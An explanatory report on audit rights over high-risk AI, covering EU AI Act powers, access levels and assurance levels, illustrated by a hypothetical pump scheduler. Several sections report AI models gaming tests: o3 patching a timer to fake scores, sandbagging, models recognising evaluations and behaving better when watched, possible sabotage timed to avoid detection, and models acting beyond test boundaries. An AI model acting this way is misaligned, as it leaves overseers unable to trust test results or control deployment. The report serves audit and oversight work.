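# Audit rights over high-risk AI systems: what regulators, infrastructure operators and independent researchers may inspect

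## What an audit right is and who can hold one

An audit right is a power, given by law or contract, to inspect an AI system, its records and the practices of the company that made it. The company has a matching duty to cooperate, whereas a company that grants access as a favour can withdraw it partway through an inspection. Public regulators seek audit rights to check whether companies obey the law. Organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity networks, want to understand the systems they have bought. Independent researchers want to find and publish dangers that nobody else has looked for.

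A hypothetical water company pumps water up to storage tanks. Because electricity is cheaper at night, it buys software that decides when each pump runs. The software sends tank levels and demand forecasts over the internet to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models), which a different company trained. It then turns the model's reply into a pump schedule. A regulator, the water company and a university researcher each want to inspect this arrangement, but no single company holds everything they would need to see.

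### The six parts of an audit right

The value of audit rights over the pump software depends on six things.

1. Who holds it. A regulator, a customer or a researcher may hold the right directly, and may or may not be free to send a hired expert instead.
2. What the holder may inspect. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, an essay on how audits help to hold AI companies to account, separates the model, the application built on it and the governance of the whole. For the water company these would be the frontier model, the scheduling software, and the way the companies involved handle updates and faults.
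3. How deep the access goes. With black-box access an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access the auditor can inspect and run the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers that training has set.
4. What triggers it: a fixed date, an accident, a suspicion, or simply the holder's wish. Timing matters here, because outsiders can examine a system before its release only if the company invites them or the law requires it.
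5. What the inspected party must do. It may have to hand over documents, open test accounts, let its engineers answer questions, or keep logs that it would otherwise delete.
6. What follows a refusal or a bad finding. This could be a fine, an order to fix the fault, the end of a contract, or publication. It could also be nothing.

A gap in one part can make the others nearly worthless. If the water company's contract lets it see "all relevant records" on thirty days' notice but provides no remedy when the supplier refuses, the company can do little more than ask for them. The sixth part matters even when everyone cooperates because, as Diakopoulos stresses, an audit only produces information, and somebody else has to understand it and act on it.

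### Audits and their neighbours

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria or claims, and it ends in a reported finding. An evaluation is narrower and tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Running the pump software through a thousand simulated days and counting the empty tanks is an evaluation. The count becomes part of an audit once someone compares it with a standard and reports whether the software met it.

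Diakopoulos puts more weight on independence, and suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word when a product team checks its own product. Because people use "audit" loosely, anyone who sees the word in a company's publicity should find out who did the checking and against what criteria.

In European product law, a conformity assessment is a check that a product meets the legal requirements. Certain products must pass one before a company may sell them in the EU. Sometimes a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a national authority, carries out the assessment. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, a company that makes and sells AI for critical infrastructure carries out the assessment itself.

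In certification, a body attests that a product or an organisation meets a standard. Buyers usually see the certificate but not the findings behind it, and they can easily mistake what it covers. For instance, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company certified to it can still sell a faulty product, such as a scheduling tool that empties tanks.

Auditors also classify audits by the relationship between the auditor and the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier or sends someone to do it. In a third-party audit, an outside body with no stake in the sale, such as a regulator or a certification body, does the checking. The water company's audit of its supplier would therefore be second-party. The regulator's audit would be third-party, and so would the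 researcher's if she were given access.

Self-checking has some value, since nobody knows a system better than the people who built it. According to Diakopoulos, the value of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has. Customers have a different bias: a water company has more reason to look for faults that would interrupt its own service than for faults that would harm other people.

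### From developer to supplier to operator

The pump schedule involves three companies. The developer trained the model and holds the weights, the training data and the results of its own tests. It can also log the requests that reach its servers. The supplier rents access to the model. It gets an account, some published documentation and terms of service, and it adds its own code, instructions to the model and tests. The operator, the water company, gets a screen, a manual and a contract.

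Each company in the chain gets fewer documents and less test access than the one before it, even when all of them act in good faith. A contract binds only its parties, and the water company has no contract with the developer. If the supplier can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, it can't offer its customer deeper access. The supplier and the developer also have trade secrets to protect. The developer may also update the model, leaving the supplier with test results for a version that is no longer running.

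The developer, in turn, probably doesn't know that its model schedules pumps in a particular town, and it has no record of the night when a tank ran low. An auditor who wants all the relevant information may need access to several companies, as Diakopoulos points out for applications that rely on another developer's model.

Article 25 of the AI Act counteracts this thinning, but only for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a "provider" puts an AI system on the market under its own name and a "deployer" uses it, so in the example the supplier is the provider and the water company is the deployer. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, reworded the article. The provider of a high-risk system and any company whose model or component goes into it must now agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the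 provider needs to comply. A breach can lead to a fine. Publishers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

This duty benefits only the supplier. The water company receives instructions for use, but the Act does not make it a party to the agreement between the supplier and the developer.

Article 25 also covers a customer that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If the water company bought a general office assistant and set it to run safety controls, the company would legally become the provider. The original provider would then have to give it technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But that obligation does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

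Article 25 leaves room for argument about whether a single line in the terms of service counts as "clearly specified". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the related question of what a provider intends its system for. Under the guidelines, a provider cannot rely on a bare exclusion of high-risk uses if its examples or product positioning promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and they do not settle what "clearly specified" means.

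### What counts as high-risk in the EU

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is based on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must pass a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices and lifts are typical examples. Machinery is also in Annex I, but the Omnibus moved it to a part of the annex where most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly.

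The other route runs through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category by showing that it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or meets one of two similar conditions, as long as it does not profile people. Adding a human supervisor is not enough, because the European Commission treats human oversight as something the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

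The critical-infrastructure entry, point 2 of the annex, covers AI systems that providers intend as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its scope depends largely on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union rewrote in the Omnibus. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not qualify. The next paragraph greatly narrows this exclusion by providing that an AI system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

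Whether the pump software is high-risk depends partly on how its supplier describes it, because the European Union explained in the recitals to the Omnibus that the provider determines whether a system has a safety purpose. The supplier would say that the software saves electricity, which is optimisation. The test of failure depends less on anyone's description. A bad schedule can empty a tank, and when pressure drops in a water main, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks. The software is probably outside the category if independent alarms override the schedule before that happens, but the case for high-risk status looks strong if the model's output reaches the pumps without any safeguard.

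The European Commission's draft guidelines are of limited help. They date from May 2026, before the new definition took effect, and they read the category narrowly, requiring a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The Commission also tells assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. It gives two examples of high-risk systems for water, neither much like a pump scheduler: an AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system and a tool that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

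Other examples are hard to reconcile. The draft's list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts that need replacement, yet it excludes a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines because existing safety systems work independently. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, classifies anomaly detection for electricity grids as high-risk where it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not where a human operator checks the anomalies and the tool only enriches the decision. A supplier could honestly describe many products either way.

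Splitting a product into pieces should not help the supplier, because the European Commission would classify AI systems that work together towards a listed use as one system. It applies the same approach to AI agents that coordinate their actions.

The European Commission also interprets the Act to mean that the system is high-risk only if the company using it is a "critical entity", meaning one that a member state has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on resilience. The company does not have to tell its suppliers that it is one, so a supplier may not know whether its product is high-risk when a particular customer uses it. The Commission responds that the water company can require compliance with the Act in its purchase terms without giving the reason. This is workable, but the operator's protection then depends on what it thought to put in the contract.

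None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. One reason for the delay is missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one of the European standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A pump scheduler sold to a private water company in 2026 could therefore run for years without being subject to the duties.

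### How US frontier laws draw the line

American state laws on frontier models base their requirements mainly on the developer and little on how the model is used. California's 2025 law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Illinois also bases its requirements on the developer. The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models based on their capabilities, but its high-risk category does not depend on computing power or revenue.

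The EU and Californian approaches cover different systems. A small firm's modest model that controls chlorine dosing at a waterworks could well be high-risk in the EU but would never reach California's thresholds. The frontier model behind the pump schedule can meet the Californian definition whatever it is used for. The supplier, whose code turns the model's output into commands for the pumps, has no duties under the Californian law because it trained no frontier model.

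## What auditors need to see, and what each level of access can show

An auditor who can only feed tank levels into the pump software learns less than one who can inspect the model behind it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the original case that querying a model from outside is not enough, and later proposals for deeper access build on it. One of these, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), separates three things that people tend to group together as "access": how far into the model the auditor can reach, how much the company discloses about it, and how long the auditor gets. It places a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access, where the auditor sees some internals or can train the model further.

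### Black-box queries

Black-box access is enough to prove that a fault exists. If an auditor enters the demand forecast for a hot bank holiday and the software returns a schedule that drains the tank, the auditor has shown a fault without looking inside the model. Auditors can also find dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) this way.

Auditors find more if the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, trained without refusals, or lets them switch off the safety filters. They can then tell whether the model is unable to do something or a safeguard is stopping it. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, since the auditor sees only outputs.

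Proving that a fault doesn't exist is much harder. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably miss it. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks.

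### How much a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the software fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

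After 1,000 simulated days without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the pump software fails on fewer than 3 days in 1,000. At just under that rate, a tank could still run empty about once a year. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 82 years of daily schedules. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough, because a supplier with 500 sites would see about 18 failures a year.

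All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand runs of the same fifty scenarios may provide little more evidence than fifty trials if the scenario mostly determines the outcome. Suppose also that 1% of real days involve something the simulator never produces, such as a burst main together with a faulty level sensor. The software could fail on every one of those days, and the trials would not show it. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 100, and running the simulator for longer doesn't lower it. Trials are even less representative when users are hostile, because those users search for inputs that make the software fail. The count of trials also has to start again whenever the model is updated.

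A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them causes the same trouble, because none of the trials show how it behaves in real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage of AI safety research and found no instances. But the institute warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of not being caught. Anthropic (2026) printed this warning in the model's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. More trials would help detect rare sabotage, but not sabotage by a model that waits until it is confident of not being caught.

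### Output probabilities and reasoning traces

A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. An auditor who can see these probabilities needs fewer trials. If the model gives "all pumps off" a 1 in 10,000 chance on a certain input, a black-box tester might need tens of thousands of samples to notice, whereas an auditor with the probabilities can see it in a single query. But that probability applies only to that input and that exact wording. If the model reasons at length before answering, the probability also depends on the reasoning it produced that time. Access to probabilities also does not make the test inputs more realistic.

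Auditors can learn more by reading the "chain of thought" that many models write out before they answer. They can often tell from it whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it, or see that a good score came from cheating. Charnock and colleagues class raw reasoning traces as black-box access because they are a kind of output, but developers don't always share them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who describe the UK institute's methods for testing alignment, had full traces for the Anthropic models they studied but none for GPT-5.

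METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 is a useful example of a tester stating what its access could not rule out. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested the model before its release. The work took 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), and OpenAI shared some of its internal results. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of all task attempts. In one task about speeding up a computation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by patching the timer to record an implausibly short time.

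A model that games its tests might also hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging. METR noticed no signs of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but said that outputs might not reveal it and that detecting it reliably would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. METR did not take the results to mean that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but concluded that testing a finished model gives outsiders only "limited safety assurances". The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* quotes METR as saying that such testing "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

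### Models that recognise a test

By 2026 there was strong evidence that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

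Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to. It is less clear whether models act on that recognition. The most direct evidence comes from a joint project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) recounts how the researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model partway through its tasks. The rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

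Other results are weaker or point the other way. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which frontier models control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. This is only a correlation, and suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes across the benchmark. In one episode the model reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. An experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), found that making models more or less aware of a test changed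 their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model.

The o3 experiment deserves the most weight because the researchers intervened instead of only observing, but it covers a single model that is now old. An auditor has no good reason to assume either a large effect or none in a new model, and so has to measure it.

Reading what a model writes about being tested is a poor way to judge whether it can recognise a test. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of the UK institute's test interactions, against about 11% for the two earlier models in the comparison, so someone who read only the transcripts would have thought that models were getting worse at recognising tests. But when the institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

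Apollo Research had early access to the same model and found that it often mentioned being tested. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment because it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo later tested Argon, a version of Google's Gemini 4, which misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But Argon also mentioned being tested much more often, at one point writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". These more frequent mentions lowered Apollo's confidence in the improvement.

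Better test results can therefore be ambiguous. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR believes ordinary testing before release cannot settle that question, because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

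### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets an auditor train a finished model further on data the auditor chooses. It can bring out abilities that refusals or sandbagging hide, which gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. This matters most when other people could also fine-tune the model, either because the developer publishes the weights or because it sells fine-tuning as a service.

Fine-tuning alters the model, however. If a fine-tuned copy is good at attacking control systems, that shows someone could train the model to do this, but not how the unaltered model will behave when it schedules pumps. If fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, how strongly this suggests that the model lacks it depends on the auditor's data and effort.

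### White-box access

With white-box access, the auditor can study and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from those numbers. Another is steering, which means pushing the activations towards or away from a concept to see how the output changes.

These tools can help auditors study whether a model recognises a test and how that affects its behaviour. Apollo Research reports that the outputs of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview stated that it was being tested 0.8% of the time, but Anthropic's analysis of its internals found signs of recognition 6.5% of the time. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations of being tested in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This kind of steering comes closer than any number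 of ordinary trials to measuring how a model behaves when it treats a situation as real. White-box methods have also found harmful behaviours in openly available models that questioning without access to the internals had missed.

White-box access has limits too. A probe detects the concept its makers trained it on, so a clean result doesn't rule out a problem they never thought of, and researchers can misinterpret what an activation represents. Outside auditors also have little experience with closed models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of none that had tried full white-box access to one, and Anthropic's own staff carried out the studies of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

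Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. It also wants them to have any steering tool the developer uses in its own tests. Apollo is paid to do such evaluations, so it has an interest in the answer, but the gap between 0.8% and 6.5% is a good argument for providing at least the activations.

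### Training data, documents, staff and internal use

Some questions concern the developer's conduct rather than the model's behaviour. For example, an auditor may need to find out whether the developer trained the model on material about attacking water systems, whether it published only the best three of ten safety tests, and whether anyone follows its written release procedure.

Training data helps an auditor predict what a model may have learned, and so what to test for, but it can't establish how the model will behave. Full reports and transcripts of the developer's own tests can expose cherry-picked results and show whether a low score reflects a weak model or an inadequate test. Interviews with staff help an auditor compare written procedures with what staff do in practice. Records of computing use can point to an undisclosed training run. But all of this evidence comes from the developer,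 which could leave things out, and none of it replaces testing the system itself.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor needs this wider view because an audit can be right about the component it examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. They call this an abstraction error. The auditor may examine the company's safest product while a riskier one runs elsewhere. The configuration may change after the audit, as it would if the pump software's supplier rewrote its instructions to the model. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. Or the company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor checked.

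Outsiders can see almost nothing of internal deployment, the developer's use of its own models in its research and operations. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators need access much like an employee's to judge whether a developer monitors its internal AI agents properly and whether those agents can get round their restrictions. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in its first assessment of this kind, at Anthropic in March 2026.

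### From levels of access to levels of assurance

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three access levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access, including reasoning traces and helpful-only versions, with basic information about training data and safeguards. It supports basic assurance and will probably reveal only obvious vulnerabilities. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models.
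- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, the responses of the safety filters and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. The auditor can stress-test safeguards and design tests for this particular model. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** adds activations, gradients (which show how changes inside the model would affect its output), a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal reports. It probably gives the most accurate results, and might suit cases where the decision to release depends on them.

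Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, and the three levels are meant to specify what that means. This is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the code. What the European Commission itself may demand is a separate legal question.

The access levels describe what an auditor receives. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence a reader may place in the auditor's conclusion.

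| Level | Typical access and duration | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, reasoning traces and a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews, over months | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
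| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything, over years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that extend to hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

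The wording of an auditor's conclusion should change with the level. At AAL-1, an auditor might write that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor would need at least AAL-3 to say that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size.

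The two scales don't correspond exactly. AAL-1 typically includes the model's raw scores for each possible next token, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. Even full access to one model cannot raise an audit to AAL-3, because that level concerns the whole company. A water company that reads "independently audited" in a supplier's brochure should ask what assurance level the audit reached as well as what kind of access the auditors had.

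Access at any level on either scale is of little use if the auditor has no time to use it. Charnock and colleagues include at least 20 business days in AL1, following the code of practice, but testing periods in 2026 were often far shorter. The UK institute's work on Opus 4.6 took three working days. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In September, Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra over three days and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. In that time, an evaluator can run its existing tests, but it can hardly design new ones for an unfamiliar model or find out why a strange result occurred.

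### When less access is enough

Audits with deeper access cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing methods. Developers also have to spend staff time on each audit and risk leaks of their secrets, although secure testing environments can reduce that risk.

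Testing with weakened safeguards has its own dangers. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside testing organisations. The company attributed the incidents to a combination of test configurations, controls and the models' growing capabilities.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends more limited access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests carry less risk, work on any kind of model and examine the system's actual behaviour. But the paper goes too far in calling their results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, because models can now recognise some tests and may behave differently in them. It is still fair to ask when more access is needed,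 and Brundage and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a lower assurance level can be the right choice where a mistaken audit would do little damage.

If independent alarms override a bad pump schedule, the water company may learn more from testing the alarms than from examining the model's activations. It can also run the software in parallel with its existing controls, feeding it live tank levels without letting its schedules reach the pumps. The inputs are then real and give the model little indication that its schedules won't be used. But this is slow. A year of daily schedules gives 365 trials, and even if none fails, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 120.

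## What EU regulators can compel

Outside evaluators need the developer's consent to get a model's weights or another three weeks to test it. EU regulators can require access, but how much they get depends on what they are inspecting. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe and lawful, supervise most AI systems, and one of them would inspect the pump software. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as the one the software relies on, and has much more extensive explicit rights of access.

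### What national authorities can inspect

Article 74 of the AI Act extends the EU's general 2019 market surveillance regulation to AI systems. Under that regulation, authorities can demand technical documents, inspect premises without warning, or buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it.

*Article 74*, in the European Commission's current official text, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authority needs them for its task. The authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements, and has either exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the supplier's data and documents or found them insufficient.

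Suppose a tank runs dry one night. The inspector would ask for the technical documentation and the supplier's test results, then run the scheduler on that night's tank levels. If the scheduler kept returning safe schedules but the water company's records showed a dangerous one, the inspector would have a good case for seeing the code that turns the model's output into pump commands.

Article 74 does not mention model weights. An authority could argue that its general power to demand technical information covers them. The supplier could reply that lawmakers set strict conditions even for source code, and would have named the weights if they had meant to include them. This question hardly matters for the pump software, because the supplier doesn't have the weights.

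Developers hold much of the information that inspectors need. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for it, after making all appropriate efforts itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If the authority learns that the developer has since updated the model, Article 75 gives it no right to test the old version.

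The fines for misleading an inspector are modest for a small firm. The Act caps fines for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and mid-sized ones. A pump-software firm with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk at most €50,000 for giving false information, compared with €150,000 for breaching its main duties under the Act.

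### Requests from fundamental-rights bodies

Article 77 covers public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. An equality body might suspect that a hiring tool scores older applicants lower. The original article let it request the documentation directly, as long as it told the market surveillance authority. Since the Digital Omnibus changed the article, the equality body has to go through the market surveillance authority, which must share what it holds and, where necessary, get the rest from the company "without undue delay".

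Companies benefit because they deal with one authority instead of several. The equality body loses some control because it now depends on how quickly another agency acts and what that agency considers necessary. It can still ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system if the documents don't show whether anyone's rights were infringed. Public bodies also keep their powers under other laws, so a data protection authority, for example, can still open its own investigation into how the tool uses personal data.

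### The few systems that need an outside assessor

Market surveillance authorities mostly act once a product is on sale. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, Article 43 leaves the conformity assessment to the supplier, so no outsider has to check the system before then. The exception is biometrics, which covers systems such as remote face recognition. A biometrics supplier can assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant European standards. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. If those standards are still missing when the duties start, every biometrics supplier will need a notified body.

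Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines both the supplier's quality management system (its procedures for designing and testing AI) and the product's technical documentation. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data when it needs them. It can tell the supplier to run more tests, and must run its own if it isn't satisfied with the supplier's.

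A notified body can also obtain the trained model and its parameters, which Article 74 doesn't expressly give a market surveillance authority. It must make a reasoned request, and can do so only after every other reasonable way of checking the system has proved insufficient. If the system fails the assessment, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

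After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits, can visit the places where the supplier designs and tests its systems, and must assess changes that could affect compliance. The supplier chooses the body, but must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another one, so the supplier can't run two assessments and keep the better result.

AI in products such as medical devices and lifts is assessed under the law for that product. If that law requires a notified body, the same body also checks the AI, with the same rights to data and parameters. Under the Omnibus, bodies already designated for such products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

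The right to examine parameters therefore covers face recognition and some medical devices, but not software that could empty a town's water tanks. Annex VII gives critical infrastructure operators no access, although they know their equipment and many answer to sector regulators.

### When the AI Office takes over from national authorities

The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or a company in the same group. If a frontier developer builds a hiring tool on its own model, for instance, the AI Office supervises the tool. The Office also has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

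Critical infrastructure is an exception to the rule about systems and models from the same company. If the frontier developer sold a high-risk pump scheduler directly to the water company, a national authority would still supervise it. But the exception covers only systems in the critical-infrastructure category, so a dispute over what counts as a safety component can also decide who the regulator is. If the developer established that its scheduler only saved electricity and was not a safety component, supervision would pass to the AI Office, which would have few duties to enforce for that system.

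Over the systems it supervises, the AI Office can:

- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs it
- order the company to explain its system and give access to it
- order the company to keep data and documents that it might otherwise delete
- appoint outside experts and auditors
- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates

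If national law requires a judge's permission to enter premises, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, naming the companies and any penalties. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

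### Powers that arrived before the duties

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III systems, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in Annex I products, to August 2028, but it did not postpone the powers to inspect these systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the Act online, and its page *Article 74* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the article took effect.

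For now, national authorities can use their inspection powers to enforce only a few duties. They can look into banned practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, and breaches of the transparency rules. If an authority asked the pump supplier for its high-risk technical documentation in 2026, the supplier might have none, because the duty to write it hasn't started. A request for source code would probably fail too, because an authority can demand the code only if it needs it to assess requirements that don't yet apply.

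Many authorities were not ready anyway. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate them. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union gave the "delayed establishment" of national governance and conformity assessment as one reason for changing the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 member states were still comparing experiences of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate how they apply the Act.

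The postponement gives national authorities until December 2027 to hire people who can analyse what they obtain, such as training sets. A small country can call on the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, though it may have to pay for their time. Authorities can also propose joint investigations, coordinated by the AI Office, into types of high-risk system that pose a serious risk in several countries. None of these arrangements has been tested on high-risk systems, and they can't be tested properly until the duties apply.

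### How the Commission gets information about a model

General-purpose models are on a faster timetable. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. All developers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that the most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and protect the model against theft.

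In its published guidance, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

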